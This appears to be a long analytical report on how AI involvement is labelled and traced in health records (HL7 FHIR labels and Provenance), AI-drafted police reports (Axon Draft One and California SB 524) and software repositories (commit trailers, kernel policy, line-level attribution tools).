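The AI system has its own entry, a Device resource, with its manufacturer and version. The clinician appears as a second agent, separate from the software. A model card is a document in which developers describe a model, including its training data.

This covers most of what an auditor would want to know: which system ran, what input it used, and who approved the result. If a hospital discovers that a model misreads certain results, staff can also use this information to find the affected records. HL7 describes how they can search for every Provenance that names the model and follow the links to those records. They can do the same for a faulty prompt if the hospital stored the prompt as a separate resource. If each Provenance contains its own copy, staff have to open the Provenances to check the prompts. HL7 treats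 the records found this way as needing review, not as proven errors.

PROV distinguishes what an activity used from what its output derives from, but the guide gives prompts and model cards the role "derivation". HL7 explains that this is the broadest term available today and that later versions of FHIR have a more suitable one. An auditor should therefore not take "derivation" as evidence that a particular input shaped the diagnosis.

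The list of inputs may also be incomplete. In one of HL7's scenarios, an AI system helps a clinician prepare for a patient's check-up. The system may search the full medical history, but the Provenance lists only the information that the AI determined was relevant and used. The list is therefore partly the AI's own report of what it used, which Wang and colleagues rate as the weakest kind of provenance link. A separate audit log could show the full search, but the guide does not define one.

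In the same scenario, the AI system writes a temporary analysis, which the clinician reads and discusses with the patient. The hospital keeps only the final report. The label and the Provenance both record that AI assisted, but nobody can later compare the AI system's advice with what the clinician wrote.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, shows why that comparison matters. It is running a pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), drawing on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the AI system in Texas approved 62% of requests and that 84% were approved after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. HL7's guide includes an example of this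 kind of decision, drafted by AI and verified by a person. But if an insurer stored only the final decision with its Provenance, an auditor would see an AI author and a human verifier without being able to tell whether the verifier had accepted the draft or overturned it.

Labeling gets more complicated when several models work in sequence. In the German system, one model turns speech into text, another program removes identifying details, and a language model then proposes FHIR resources for the doctor to approve. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource, with a dictation label and its own Provenance, before the next model uses it. At the August meeting, Gino Canessa of Microsoft said that a phone call used to fill in a questionnaire would need three Provenances, one each for the transcription, the extraction and the filling-in. The guide has no rules for such chains.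 If a developer records only the last model, a transcription error will appear to come from the language model.

### What HL7 requires and what it leaves optional

HL7 changed its position on labels in a draft written after the ballot, strongly recommending them but not enforcing them, because "the presence of tags may have adverse effects" in some uses. The draft did not name these effects, but a plausible one is that a clinician discounts a correct diagnosis because AI wrote it, much as a viewer may dismiss a genuine photograph after a trivial AI edit.

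By August 2026, opinion had moved towards a compulsory label. At the meeting summarised by Health Samurai, John Moehrke, one of the guide's authors, said that a program that couldn't rely on labels would have to look for a Provenance every time. HL7's list of changes since the ballot now includes a mandatory label on the resource. The adverse effects presumably remain, but a label that senders can omit would be of little use to an auditor.

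Provenance is optional. In the ballot text, HL7 called full recording of the process "very verbose" and suggested that it might not be justified after an organisation's initial period with a model. That is understandable for routine care. But if a hospital records everything for three months and then keeps only the labels, and a model update a year later introduces errors, the hospital will know which records involved AI but not which involved the new version.

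A hospital could reduce the overhead by storing each model version and each standard prompt once and linking every Provenance to them. For some resources, it could record only a direct link to the model. An Observation, for example, can name the device that produced it, and HL7 accepts such a link as a way to trace a model's output. The link would not identify the prompt or the reviewer, but it would be enough for a recall.

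The label also does not show how much AI contributed. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a participant in the project, distinguishes data that AI wrote, data that AI recommended and a person approved, and data that a person wrote with some AI help. AIAST covers all three. The ballot version included experimental codes for more detail, partly because AIAST does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output, but HL7 has since removed them. A reader therefore needs the optional Provenance to learn how much AI influenced the data.

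The model card may be missing as well. Since January 2025, US rules have required certified record software that offers predictive tools to give users 31 facts about each tool, such as its training data, known risks and performance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the government finalised a rule in October 2026 ending this requirement on 28 December. Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Some public commenters replied that its real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. A Provenance can still link to a model card, but a US hospital may now have to require the card in its contract with the vendor.

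### Unsigned labels and lost labels

Anyone who can edit a FHIR resource may be able to add or delete an AIAST label, because the label itself is not signed. HL7 describes the marks as declarations by the system that produced the data, and its guide does not cover detecting AI use. A Provenance can hold a digital signature, but HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance* (2025), an early draft of the format, makes it optional. A hospital that signs its resources should include the *meta* block in the signature, since the main label is there. It would also have to choose one consistent way to write each resource as bytes, as with any signed JSON.

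Accidental loss is probably more common than forgery. HL7 requires a receiving system to be able to recognise the label, but does not require it to store the label or pass it on. If a second hospital imports the blood culture diagnosis without its label and later sends it to an insurer, the diagnosis will look like any other code. The guide also does not yet support HL7's other formats, v2 and CDA, so the label has no agreed place when a program converts a FHIR resource into one of them.

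A Provenance is even easier to leave behind when a program copies a report, because the Provenance points to the report but the report contains no link back. Participants in the September 2025 connectathon complained that Provenance was hard to work with. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* attributes this to unfamiliarity and suggests using the label as a cue to search for a Provenance, asking the server to return any Provenance along with the resource, or embedding the Provenance in the resource.

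The first of these needs a second request, which can fail for ordinary technical reasons. In a separate test of insurance data at the same event, Washington State's app retrieved data from three of the six servers it tried, according to the *Connectathon 40 Track Report*. The failures mostly involved permissions and web security settings.

HL7 forbids recipients from treating a missing Provenance as evidence that AI was not involved, and calls the label the "always-present" indicator. The label is always present only if every system that handled the record has followed the guide. Suppose AI influenced 30% of the resources in an archive and 80% of those have labels. By the coverage formula given earlier, an unlabelled resource has about an 8% chance of being AI-influenced. If a transfer to another system loses half of the labels without changing any diagnoses, the chance rises to about 20%.

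### Copied text

Clinicians routinely copy text from old notes into new ones. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, a 2022 study in JAMA Network Open by Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, analysed about 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in notes from 2020, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. The notes predate the widespread use of language models to draft clinical text, so the figures describe copying habits that existed before AI drafts became common and don't measure copying of AI text.

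AIAST labels a resource or a field, but not the words in it. If a clinician copies the conclusion of the blood culture report into a progress note, the label stays with the report. HL7's rule arguably requires a label on the new note too, since AI influenced part of it, but the software that saves the note would need a record of where the pasted words came from. If an AI-drafted sentence appears in Monday's note and clinicians copy it forward each day until Friday, the chart contains five copies of the sentence and only one has a label. Laundering through human edits can therefore happen without anyone changing the wording.

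Record software could instead track each paste and label the new note automatically. That would avoid the gaps, but repeated copying could eventually put the label on most notes. Suppose each new note has a 10% chance of containing fresh AI text, and clinicians always copy the previous note forward in full. By the twentieth note, about 88% of charts would have the label on their latest note (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the label would no longer help a reviewer choose which notes to check. Field labels would not help much either, because the text of a note is often a single field.

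Provenance has a more precise option, which is to give an input the role "quotation". The record software could use this role to list the blood culture report as a quoted source of the progress note, and an auditor could then follow the link back to the labelled original. This would work only when a clinician copies within one record system.

An auditor with access to the whole chart can also find copies without any link, by searching later notes for passages from a labelled resource. Steinkamp and colleagues measured duplication in a similar way, by matching the text of notes. The search works only if the hospital kept the labelled original, and it becomes less reliable as clinicians reword what they paste.

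## Police reports: keeping the AI's first draft

A hospital that keeps an AI-written passage can search later notes for copies of it. Similarly, California now requires police agencies to keep the AI's first draft when an officer uses AI to write a report. The agency must store the draft for as long as it stores the report, so that a reader can compare the two. The mark of AI use is therefore mainly a separate document stored with the report.

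Much of the debate behind this law concerned Draft One, a product of Axon, which makes Tasers and dominates the US market for police body cameras.

### How Draft One produces a narrative

When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, and software transcribes it. The officer can ask for a draft five minutes later. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes the process:

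1. The officer selects one or more recordings.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether anyone made an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words.
3. The software suggests details that may be missing from the transcript. The officer can type or dictate rough notes, which the AI will reword and work into the narrative.
4. The AI writes a draft, with bracketed INSERT placeholders where the audio lacked necessary information.
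5. The officer corrects the draft and fills in the placeholders.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and that it matches their recollection. They then submit it in Axon's records system or paste it into another company's.

The model works from audio, not video, so a gesture gets into the draft only if someone described it aloud or the officer added it. Unrelated sounds can get in too. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that a draft in Heber City, Utah, had an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer who read that draft would catch the mistake, but prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a more plausible one in a 2024 memo. According to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, the memo said Draft One had placed an officer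 at a crime scene where he had not been.

In Axon's own records system, Draft One also uses what is already in the report's other fields. Another Axon product, Form One, uses AI to fill in such fields. Techdirt reports that during a seven-month test in Lafayette, Indiana, officers complained that Form One got names and number plates wrong. Draft One could then repeat a wrong plate number in the narrative, and an auditor who looked only at the narrative might blame Draft One for Form One's error.

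### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined police reports, emails, software settings and Axon's manuals. It concluded that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report AI had written. Axon's Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version, so the draft disappeared once an officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window.

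An Axon product manager said at a recorded roundtable that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word-processed draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of the company's software and the officer. The word-processor comparison is reasonable for the officer's later edits but much weaker for the first draft, because only that version contains the AI's wording alone.

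Axon kept logs of officers' requests for drafts, their signed acknowledgements and changes to the settings, but the logs contained no text. EFF found no function for listing every report written with the tool. When it asked the Lafayette police for such a list, the department answered that the reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, by contrast, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The office required a disclosure sentence at the bottom of each one, so an employee could search for "draft one".

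Axon had better information than its customers about which reports were AI-assisted. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request for those reports, an Axon employee exported the data from the company's internal tracking.

### What California's SB 524 requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 524*, sets four main requirements for reports that AI wrote in full or in part.

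| Requirement | What the agency must ensure | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report names every AI program used and states that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", on each page or in the body of the text | Which passages AI wrote, and which version of the program |
| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true | How the officer checked them |
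| First draft | The agency keeps the first narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence" | Later drafts |
| Audit trail | The trail identifies the person who used AI and any video or audio footage used | Who edited the text, and any notes given to the AI |

Earlier versions of the bill required a broader audit trail. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), a July analysis, prints a version in which the trail also had to identify anyone who changed the report, and the AI program was responsible for maintaining it. The final law makes the agency responsible. A later floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), notes that the Assembly's amendments "narrow audit trail requirements". Under the final law, if a supervisor rewrites a paragraph before the officer signs, the trail need not mention the supervisor.

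Some guidance still describes the broader version of the bill. *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, tells agencies to keep all drafts and record who made edits. An agency that followed this advice would do more than the law requires, which would help its auditors.

The law covers AI that drafts narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, so it might not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report. Under the law, an AI draft is also not an officer's statement, which presumably stops a lawyer from quoting the AI's wording as something the officer said.

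Utah passed a narrower law, SB 180, earlier in 2025. It requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated content and a certification that the officer checked the report for accuracy. EFF says California went further, partly by requiring police to keep first drafts.

### Police objections

California's police chiefs' association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC) opposed SB 524. PORAC argued that keeping drafts and audit trails would add staff, training and storage costs without state funding to cover them. It also feared that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to discredit sound reports, that managers might treat a clerical mistake as deliberate non-compliance, and that the definition of AI could cover spell-checkers.

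In July 2025, the bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, answered that Draft One already had everything the bill required and that agencies would only have to adjust its settings (the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed both arguments). But EFF's investigation shows that Draft One did not keep drafts then, so the sponsor was wrong on this point.

Storage is probably the weakest objection. Even at 800 words each, 3,000 drafts would total about 15 megabytes, likely less than one short body-camera video. The spell-checker objection also seems overstated, since the law's definition covers only systems that draft narratives. Staff time is a more serious concern because the tool may not save much of it. The committee cited the only randomised trial of whether the tool saves time, which found no measurable difference in how long officers spent on reports.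 The final law reduced the burden by requiring only the first draft to be kept, and it provides for state reimbursement if a state commission finds that the law imposes costs.

### Axon's retention setting

Axon added draft retention to Draft One in its US release of 11 December 2025, three weeks before the law took effect. The feature is available only to state and local police, according to the company's release notes (Axon, 2025). It is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A California agency that used Draft One without turning on retention would therefore not be keeping the drafts that the law requires.

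With the setting on, the system saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report. Authorised staff can download it as a text file and can search for drafts by officer or recording, or by report in Axon's records system. The system does not save later edited versions. Officers can ask for a shorter or longer draft before inserting one, but Axon does not specify in its guide whether the system keeps the replaced version.

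Drafts can be deleted in at least two ways. An agency can set the system to delete a draft along with its associated recordings, though Axon warns against this if reports must be kept longer than footage. The system also deletes the whole draft when someone redacts a narrative while partially sealing a case in Axon Records. An agency that wants to keep the draft has to download it first.

A larger gap is that Axon does not store the details an officer types or speaks to the AI before it writes the draft. The log records only that the officer supplied some.

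An agency can have Draft One add a disclosure at the top or bottom of each narrative, but the officer can delete it. The log still shows that the officer used the tool, so an auditor can estimate how many reports kept the disclosure. The auditor no longer has to open each officer's log, because the guide now describes a usage report for all of an agency's officers. If the logs contain 1,000 signed acknowledgements, each for a different report, and a search for the disclosure text finds 940 reports, about 6% of the reports have lost their disclosure.

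The signature can also be missing, because an officer may copy a draft in pieces of up to 250 characters and has to sign only after copying half of it. This means 1,250 characters of a 2,500-character draft could reach another company's records system without a signature. Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* reports that officers pasted AI drafts into reports they presented as their own, which bypassed all audit trails and left some police chiefs unaware of which reports AI had drafted. Under the logging that Axon now describes, the request for a draft would remain in the log, attached to the officer and the recording, but someone who started from the pasted report would see no sign of it.

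### Comparing a first draft with the final report

Suppose an officer uses Draft One for a report on a shop theft, and the agency has kept the first draft. These are five of its sentences:

| First draft | Final report |
|---|---|
| The clerk stated that the man threatened her with an object. | The clerk stated that the man threatened her with a screwdriver. |
| The man was wearing [INSERT clothing]. | The man was wearing a grey hooded top. |
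| Officer Lee searched the man's bag. | (deleted) |
| The man admitted that he had taken the jacket. | (unchanged) |
| The man smelled of alcohol. | (unchanged) |

The comparison shows that someone added "screwdriver" and "a grey hooded top" after the AI finished its draft. It was probably the officer, but it could have been a supervisor, since there are no edited versions and no record of who made changes. Someone also removed the sentence about Officer Lee. If Lee was never there, the deletion is good evidence that the officer read the draft with some care. If Lee did search the bag, the deletion is a problem, and a defence lawyer would know about it only because the agency kept the draft.

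The unchanged sentences are harder to interpret. On the recording, the officer asks, "So you took the jacket and ran?" and the man says, "Yeah." EFF points out that a person may say "yeah" just to show they are listening, and that an AI system might turn this into a confession. An auditor who plays the recording can hear the ambiguity. But the officer may have understood the answer as an admission at the time, or may have accepted the word "admitted" after reading it in the draft. The draft and the final report would be identical in either case. Experiments on how people edit and remember AI text can estimate how often people accept a draft's wording in this way, but can't establish whether this officer did.

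The AI's draft mentions alcohol, but nobody on the recording does. The officer may have typed "smelled of booze" in the notes and the AI only reworded it, or the model might have invented the detail. If the log shows that the officer gave no notes, and the report's other fields do not mention alcohol, the model probably invented it. If the log shows that there were notes, the auditor has to rely on the officer's memory of them. Keeping the notes would settle the question and take up even less space than keeping the drafts.

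Comparing the AI's draft with the final report also can't reveal what both leave out. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the American Civil Liberties Union (Stanley, 2026) warns that companies could train their AI to hide the use of their own products or make those products look good. Axon sells Tasers, so it would have a commercial reason to do this, although that is not evidence that it has. If a draft omitted a Taser warning and the officer did not add it, the comparison would show no difference, and the auditor would have to check the footage.

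EFF hoped that first drafts would let judges and lawyers readily see which portions the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. The drafts show this fairly well for wording, but to tell whether a fact came from the officer or the computer, an auditor also needs the recording and the officer's notes. The law doesn't require the agency to keep the notes or a record of what they contained.

### Why the amount of editing does not measure authorship

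Agencies can require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words in each draft before submitting it, or they can recommend a threshold that officers may ignore. The threshold is meant to make officers read the draft, and it may help with that, but the percentage is nearly useless as a measure of who wrote the report.

Axon counts words that an officer moves or deletes as changes. For a 400-word draft, the strictest threshold is 160 words. An officer could meet it by moving a 160-word passage from the end to the beginning, and every word of the report would still be the AI's. Deleting 160 words would also meet it, and the AI would have written everything that remained.

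Now suppose an officer dictates detailed notes before the AI writes anything. The draft follows the notes closely but makes one serious mistake, saying the man "admitted" the theft when he had denied it. The officer changes "admitted" to "denied", which reverses the meaning of the sentence but alters only 0.25% of the draft. The officer would have to change another 39 words to reach even the 10% threshold. Some of those changes would probably be cosmetic, and a later auditor would have to sort them from the one that mattered.

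Axon offers a more direct test of whether officers read their drafts. An agency can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. Removing them does not count towards the minimum change, and they do not appear in the saved first draft. An officer could still skim for the absurd sentences and miss a plausible false statement. EFF reports that Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards on at least three occasions.

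### Compliance and court cases in 2026

Public evidence of compliance with SB 524 consists mostly of instructions to staff. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's newsletter *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) summarised the law two weeks before it took effect. It told employees to put the disclosure on every page, but did not mention the option of putting it in the body of the text. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026) avoids the retention problem by barring officers from using generative AI to write reports, search warrants or other official documents. If an officer ignored the ban and used a public chatbot, no police log would record it.

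Instructions don't show whether agencies are keeping drafts. An inspector could check this fairly easily for Draft One because Axon's log records changes to the retention setting.

The year's clearest court dispute came from Arizona and involved a competing product, Truleo. A state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October 2026 on charges including drunk driving. The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo's AI had helped generate the report and that all its facts came from the officer. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, wrote that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations in whole or in part. He found he could not determine probable cause and released the driver, who then missed his trial date (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

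The case partly supports the police association's fear that a disclosure would count against a report. An officer who expects this result has a reason to delete the disclosure. But Fenzel's difficulty was that the disclosure gave him too little information. California's required sentence would not have given him more, because "either fully or in part" does not specify which wording was the AI's. A first draft could have shown him that. SB 524 requires the agency to keep the first draft but not to attach it to the report, so a California judge deciding on probable cause might not see it either.

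Fenzel also cited a lack of information about AI's role in a domestic violence case from the town of Gilbert. After the two cases, the county's prosecutors sent police agencies proposed wording for future disclosures, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). More specific wording could show a court which parts of a report AI drafted, but if the agency has not kept the draft, the court will have to rely on the officer's word.

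## Software repositories: AI tags on commits and on lines

Draft One discards the versions between the AI's first draft and the signed police report. Programmers rarely lose versions this way, because they keep their code in a repository that stores every version they choose to save. Most of them use a program called Git, which calls a saved version a commit. Suppose Ana Ruiz, a programmer at the invented benefits agency, uses AI to add a diagnosis to the list the agency covers. In shortened form, her commit looks like this:

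```
commit 8c1d0e4
Author: Ana Ruiz
Date:   9 March 2026

    Add M45 to the covered diagnoses

    Assisted-by: LLM
    Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz

-COVERED = ["M05", "M06"]
+COVERED = ["M05", "M06", "M45"]
```

The last two lines are the diff, which shows the changes from the previous version. "Assisted-by" and "Signed-off-by" are trailers, labelled lines at the end of the commit message that software can search for. The code 8c1d0e4 is the start of the commit's hash, which Git computes from the files, the author, the date, the message and the previous commit's hash. If someone later deleted the "Assisted-by" line, the hashes of this commit and every commit after it would change, and anyone with an older copy of the repository could notice.

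A commit's hash makes later changes to its message detectable, but Git doesn't check whether the message is true. Git takes the author's name from settings on the programmer's computer, so an AI agent running on Ana's computer can commit under her name. Git also records only committed changes. If an agent writes 200 lines and Ana rewrites half of them before committing, the repository contains a single change by Ana.

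AI agents that mark their commits do so in different ways. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, some put their own name in the author field, some add a "Co-authored-by" trailer, and some add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Each mark applies to the whole commit, even if a person wrote most of its lines.

### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

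The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has its own trailer for AI help. Until July 2026 its policy asked contributors to name the tool and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus", followed by any specialised analysis tools they had used. A separate trailer, "Signed-off-by", certifies that the contributor may legally submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a sign-off, because only a person can certify this. The person who signs also takes responsibility for reviewing all the AI-written code. AI involvement and human approval are therefore recorded separately, but a sign-off, like a typed name under a police report, does not prove careful reading.

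In *coding-assistants*, a proposal sent to the kernel's mailing list on 1 July, Brauner (2026) objected to the model names. He complained that they turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and that it was unclear what anyone gained from them. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, since most people outside the core group of contributors already ignored the existing one. As a compromise, he suggested a plain "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to look carefully.

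Three weeks later Corbet (2026) posted the change for approval under the same title, though he was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He reported that at least one maintainer (a developer who decides which changes enter part of the kernel) was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would end that practice. Two developers approved the wording without answering his question.

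A maintainer can remove a tag without leaving a trace in the repository. Kernel contributors send patches by email and the maintainer turns each email into a commit, so the hash covers only the message the maintainer kept. An auditor would have to find the original email in the mailing list's archive. Some commits, including Corbet's patch, have a Message-ID trailer that makes the email easy to find.

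The best argument for the longer tag is that developers could use it to recall a faulty model's work, as hospitals can with HL7's Provenance. The reason given in the kernel's policy was vaguer, that attribution helps track AI's evolving role in development. Brauner's point about non-disclosure weakens the case for either tag, because a search would find only the commits of people who had followed the rule. The short tag may cover more commits, if maintainers who disliked the advertising now leave the tag in place.

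Another kernel developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested a compromise in reply to Corbet. He had taught an AI agent to write tags such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which describe how the contributor used AI without naming a product. Such tags would help a reviewer more than a model name would, but they rely on the agent to describe its own work.

The kernel's policy now specifies the tag "Assisted-by: LLM". Commits from before the change still contain model names, because removing them would alter the hashes. An auditor can therefore use a faulty model's name to find some older commits but not most newer ones.

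Corbet's account doesn't suggest that the maintainer who removed the tags wanted to hide anything. Honest insiders may strip a mark they consider useless, and one they see as advertising is unlikely to last long. An organisation that prepares only for forgers and careless exports will overlook this risk.

### Project rules for and against marks

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for AI policies and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. They classified the resulting 281 policies by hand. Of these, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% state that disclosure is not required, and the rest give no guidance on disclosure. The team found no AI policy for most of the popular repositories, so the 137 policies that require disclosure represent less than 7% of the projects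 examined.

Policies that specify where to disclose AI use name the pull request description in 65% of cases and the commit message in 27%. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to a project. GitHub stores its description outside the Git repository, so someone who copies the repository to another host gets the commit trailers but not the descriptions. The file-sharing project Nextcloud requires both, and gives traceability of individual commits as the reason for the trailer. Few projects ask for much detail. Of the 122 requirements Hora and colleagues found about what to disclose, only nine concern the model version.

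*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier and smaller review, found that some projects require disclosure only when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", without defining the term. So two honest contributors could make the same change with the same tool, and only one would mark it.

Some projects require contributors to remove AI tags. The Python library Requests accepts code written with AI tools, but its contributors "must remove any LLM co-author tags" and take full ownership of every line. Under this policy, the commit record credits AI-written code to humans alone.

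Projects also give such instructions to the AI agents themselves, in files usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October and found one or both files in 26.3% of them. Among the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit AI attribution and 3.5% require it. Rules on pull request descriptions more often require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). Zarzycki found the opposing rules mostly in different repositories, so a preference for disclosure in the pull request instead of the commit probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

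The exact percentages may be unreliable because a language model sorted the rules by subject. In a check against one human reviewer, models chose the same subject area only 43–50% of the time. Most files with commit rules do not mention AI attribution, so the agent's default setting presumably determines whether a mark appears.

Instruction files can help an auditor because the repository stores their old versions. If the file in force on the date of a commit included an instruction to leave no attribution, a missing trailer is little evidence that no agent was involved. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites an estimate that 20% of projects with agent guidance or configuration files commit none of them.

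### How much AI-written code has a mark

Researchers can easily count the marked commits in a project, but that count does not give them the coverage.

In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) counted disclosures from January to September 2026 in 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects.

| Median share that disclosed AI use | Quantum projects | Other scientific Python projects |
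|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Pull requests | 0.43% | 4.56% |

All eight of the other projects have a pull request template with a question about AI use, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do, which may explain part of the difference. In a survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered a question on AI said they used it for quantum tasks. That share is not directly comparable with the 0.57%, because the survey's tasks included reading research papers and its respondents did not necessarily write any of the commits.

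The share of commits marked as AI-assisted is the share that AI helped to make multiplied by the coverage, which is the fraction of those commits that contributors marked. From a figure of 1.54% alone, a reader can't tell whether AI helped with 5% of commits and contributors marked 31% of those, or AI helped with 20% and they marked fewer than 8%. One person's habits can also dominate a project's total. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits.

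Samples selected by searching for AI terms are even harder to interpret. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) reported that 29.5% of 14,300 commits explicitly credited AI. The study found all 14,300 by searching commit messages for words such as "copilot" and "claude", so it missed commits whose authors used AI without mentioning it. The share of all AI-assisted commits that explicitly credit AI is presumably lower.

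Kraishan also found explicit credit in 80.5% of commits that mentioned Claude but only 9.0% of those that mentioned GitHub Copilot, and interprets attribution as a strategy developers use to manage their reputations. Default settings seem a simpler explanation for much of this gap, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds a co-author trailer unless the user turns it off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that the code editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. A rise in marked commits may therefore reflect a software update rather than more AI use or more openness about it.

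The share of AI commits that are marked as AI work is known exactly for at least one repository, because AI wrote everything in it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models produced a computer-checked mathematical proof over 2,778 commits. Only 788 of the commits, or 28.4%, name an agent as author or co-author, so an auditor relying on those marks would conclude that people made the other 1,990. The marks are missing because agents at first ran on the developers' computers and committed under the developers' names. The team set up separate agent accounts and trailers only later.

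Searching for several kinds of mark finds many more AI commits than searching for one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) covered more than 180 million repositories and identified 850,157 Claude Code commits up to the autumn of 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account as author would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, because most had only a line in the commit message. Even the larger figure is a lower bound, since no search can find an agent that leaves no trace. In a December 2024 snapshot, Copilot configuration files appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits had any sign of it.

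An alternative is to detect AI work from its content and compare the result with the marks. Horikawa and colleagues came closest to making this comparison. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and used signatures to label those made by five AI agents. They then removed the signatures and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be AI-made about 86% of the time.

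That is less useful than it sounds, because agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At that rate, at most a third of the commits a detector flagged were labelled as an agent's. Some of the rest may have been unsigned AI work, but the study cannot determine how many. In a related test, *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labelled as human.

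The detectors relied mainly on the length of the message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. A developer who shortens the message removes much of that evidence. One detector trained without Claude Code commits did barely better than chance on them. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help choose commits for review but cannot replace marks made at the time.

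They also describe a dispute in which the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request that added 8,770 lines, saying AI had probably written it. The contributor replied that they had only used AI to complete lines while typing. The commits had no agent signature, and neither a detector nor the available evidence could settle the dispute.

### Recording AI authorship line by line

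A trailer on a commit of 500 lines does not identify which of them AI wrote. Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, records this for each line. It does not try to recognise AI code by its style. Instead, the coding agent reports each edit through hooks, which are commands that run automatically before and after the agent does something. Git AI describes the process roughly as follows:

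1. Before the agent edits a file, a hook saves a checkpoint. Git AI attributes anything that changed since the last checkpoint to a person.
2. After the edit, another hook saves a second checkpoint and attributes the lines that just changed to the agent.
3. When the programmer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges for each agent session and attaches the list to the commit as a Git note.

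A Git note is a short text that Git stores separately from the commit it describes, so someone can add or alter a note without changing the commit's hash. The note records which lines the agent wrote, names the agent, the model and the human author, and links to the session with its prompts. The sessions are stored outside the repository, and if the company deletes them after a year, an auditor will still know which lines the agent wrote but not what anyone asked it to do.

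Programmers often rewrite their recent history before sharing it. A rebase replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and a squash combines several commits into one. Both create new commits with new hashes, but the old notes still refer to the old hashes. Git AI therefore recalculates the line ranges and writes new notes, usually within a tenth of a second. Databases would need less of this updating, because the income field in the benefit claim keeps its name when other fields change, whereas line 8 of a program becomes line 12 when someone inserts four lines above it.

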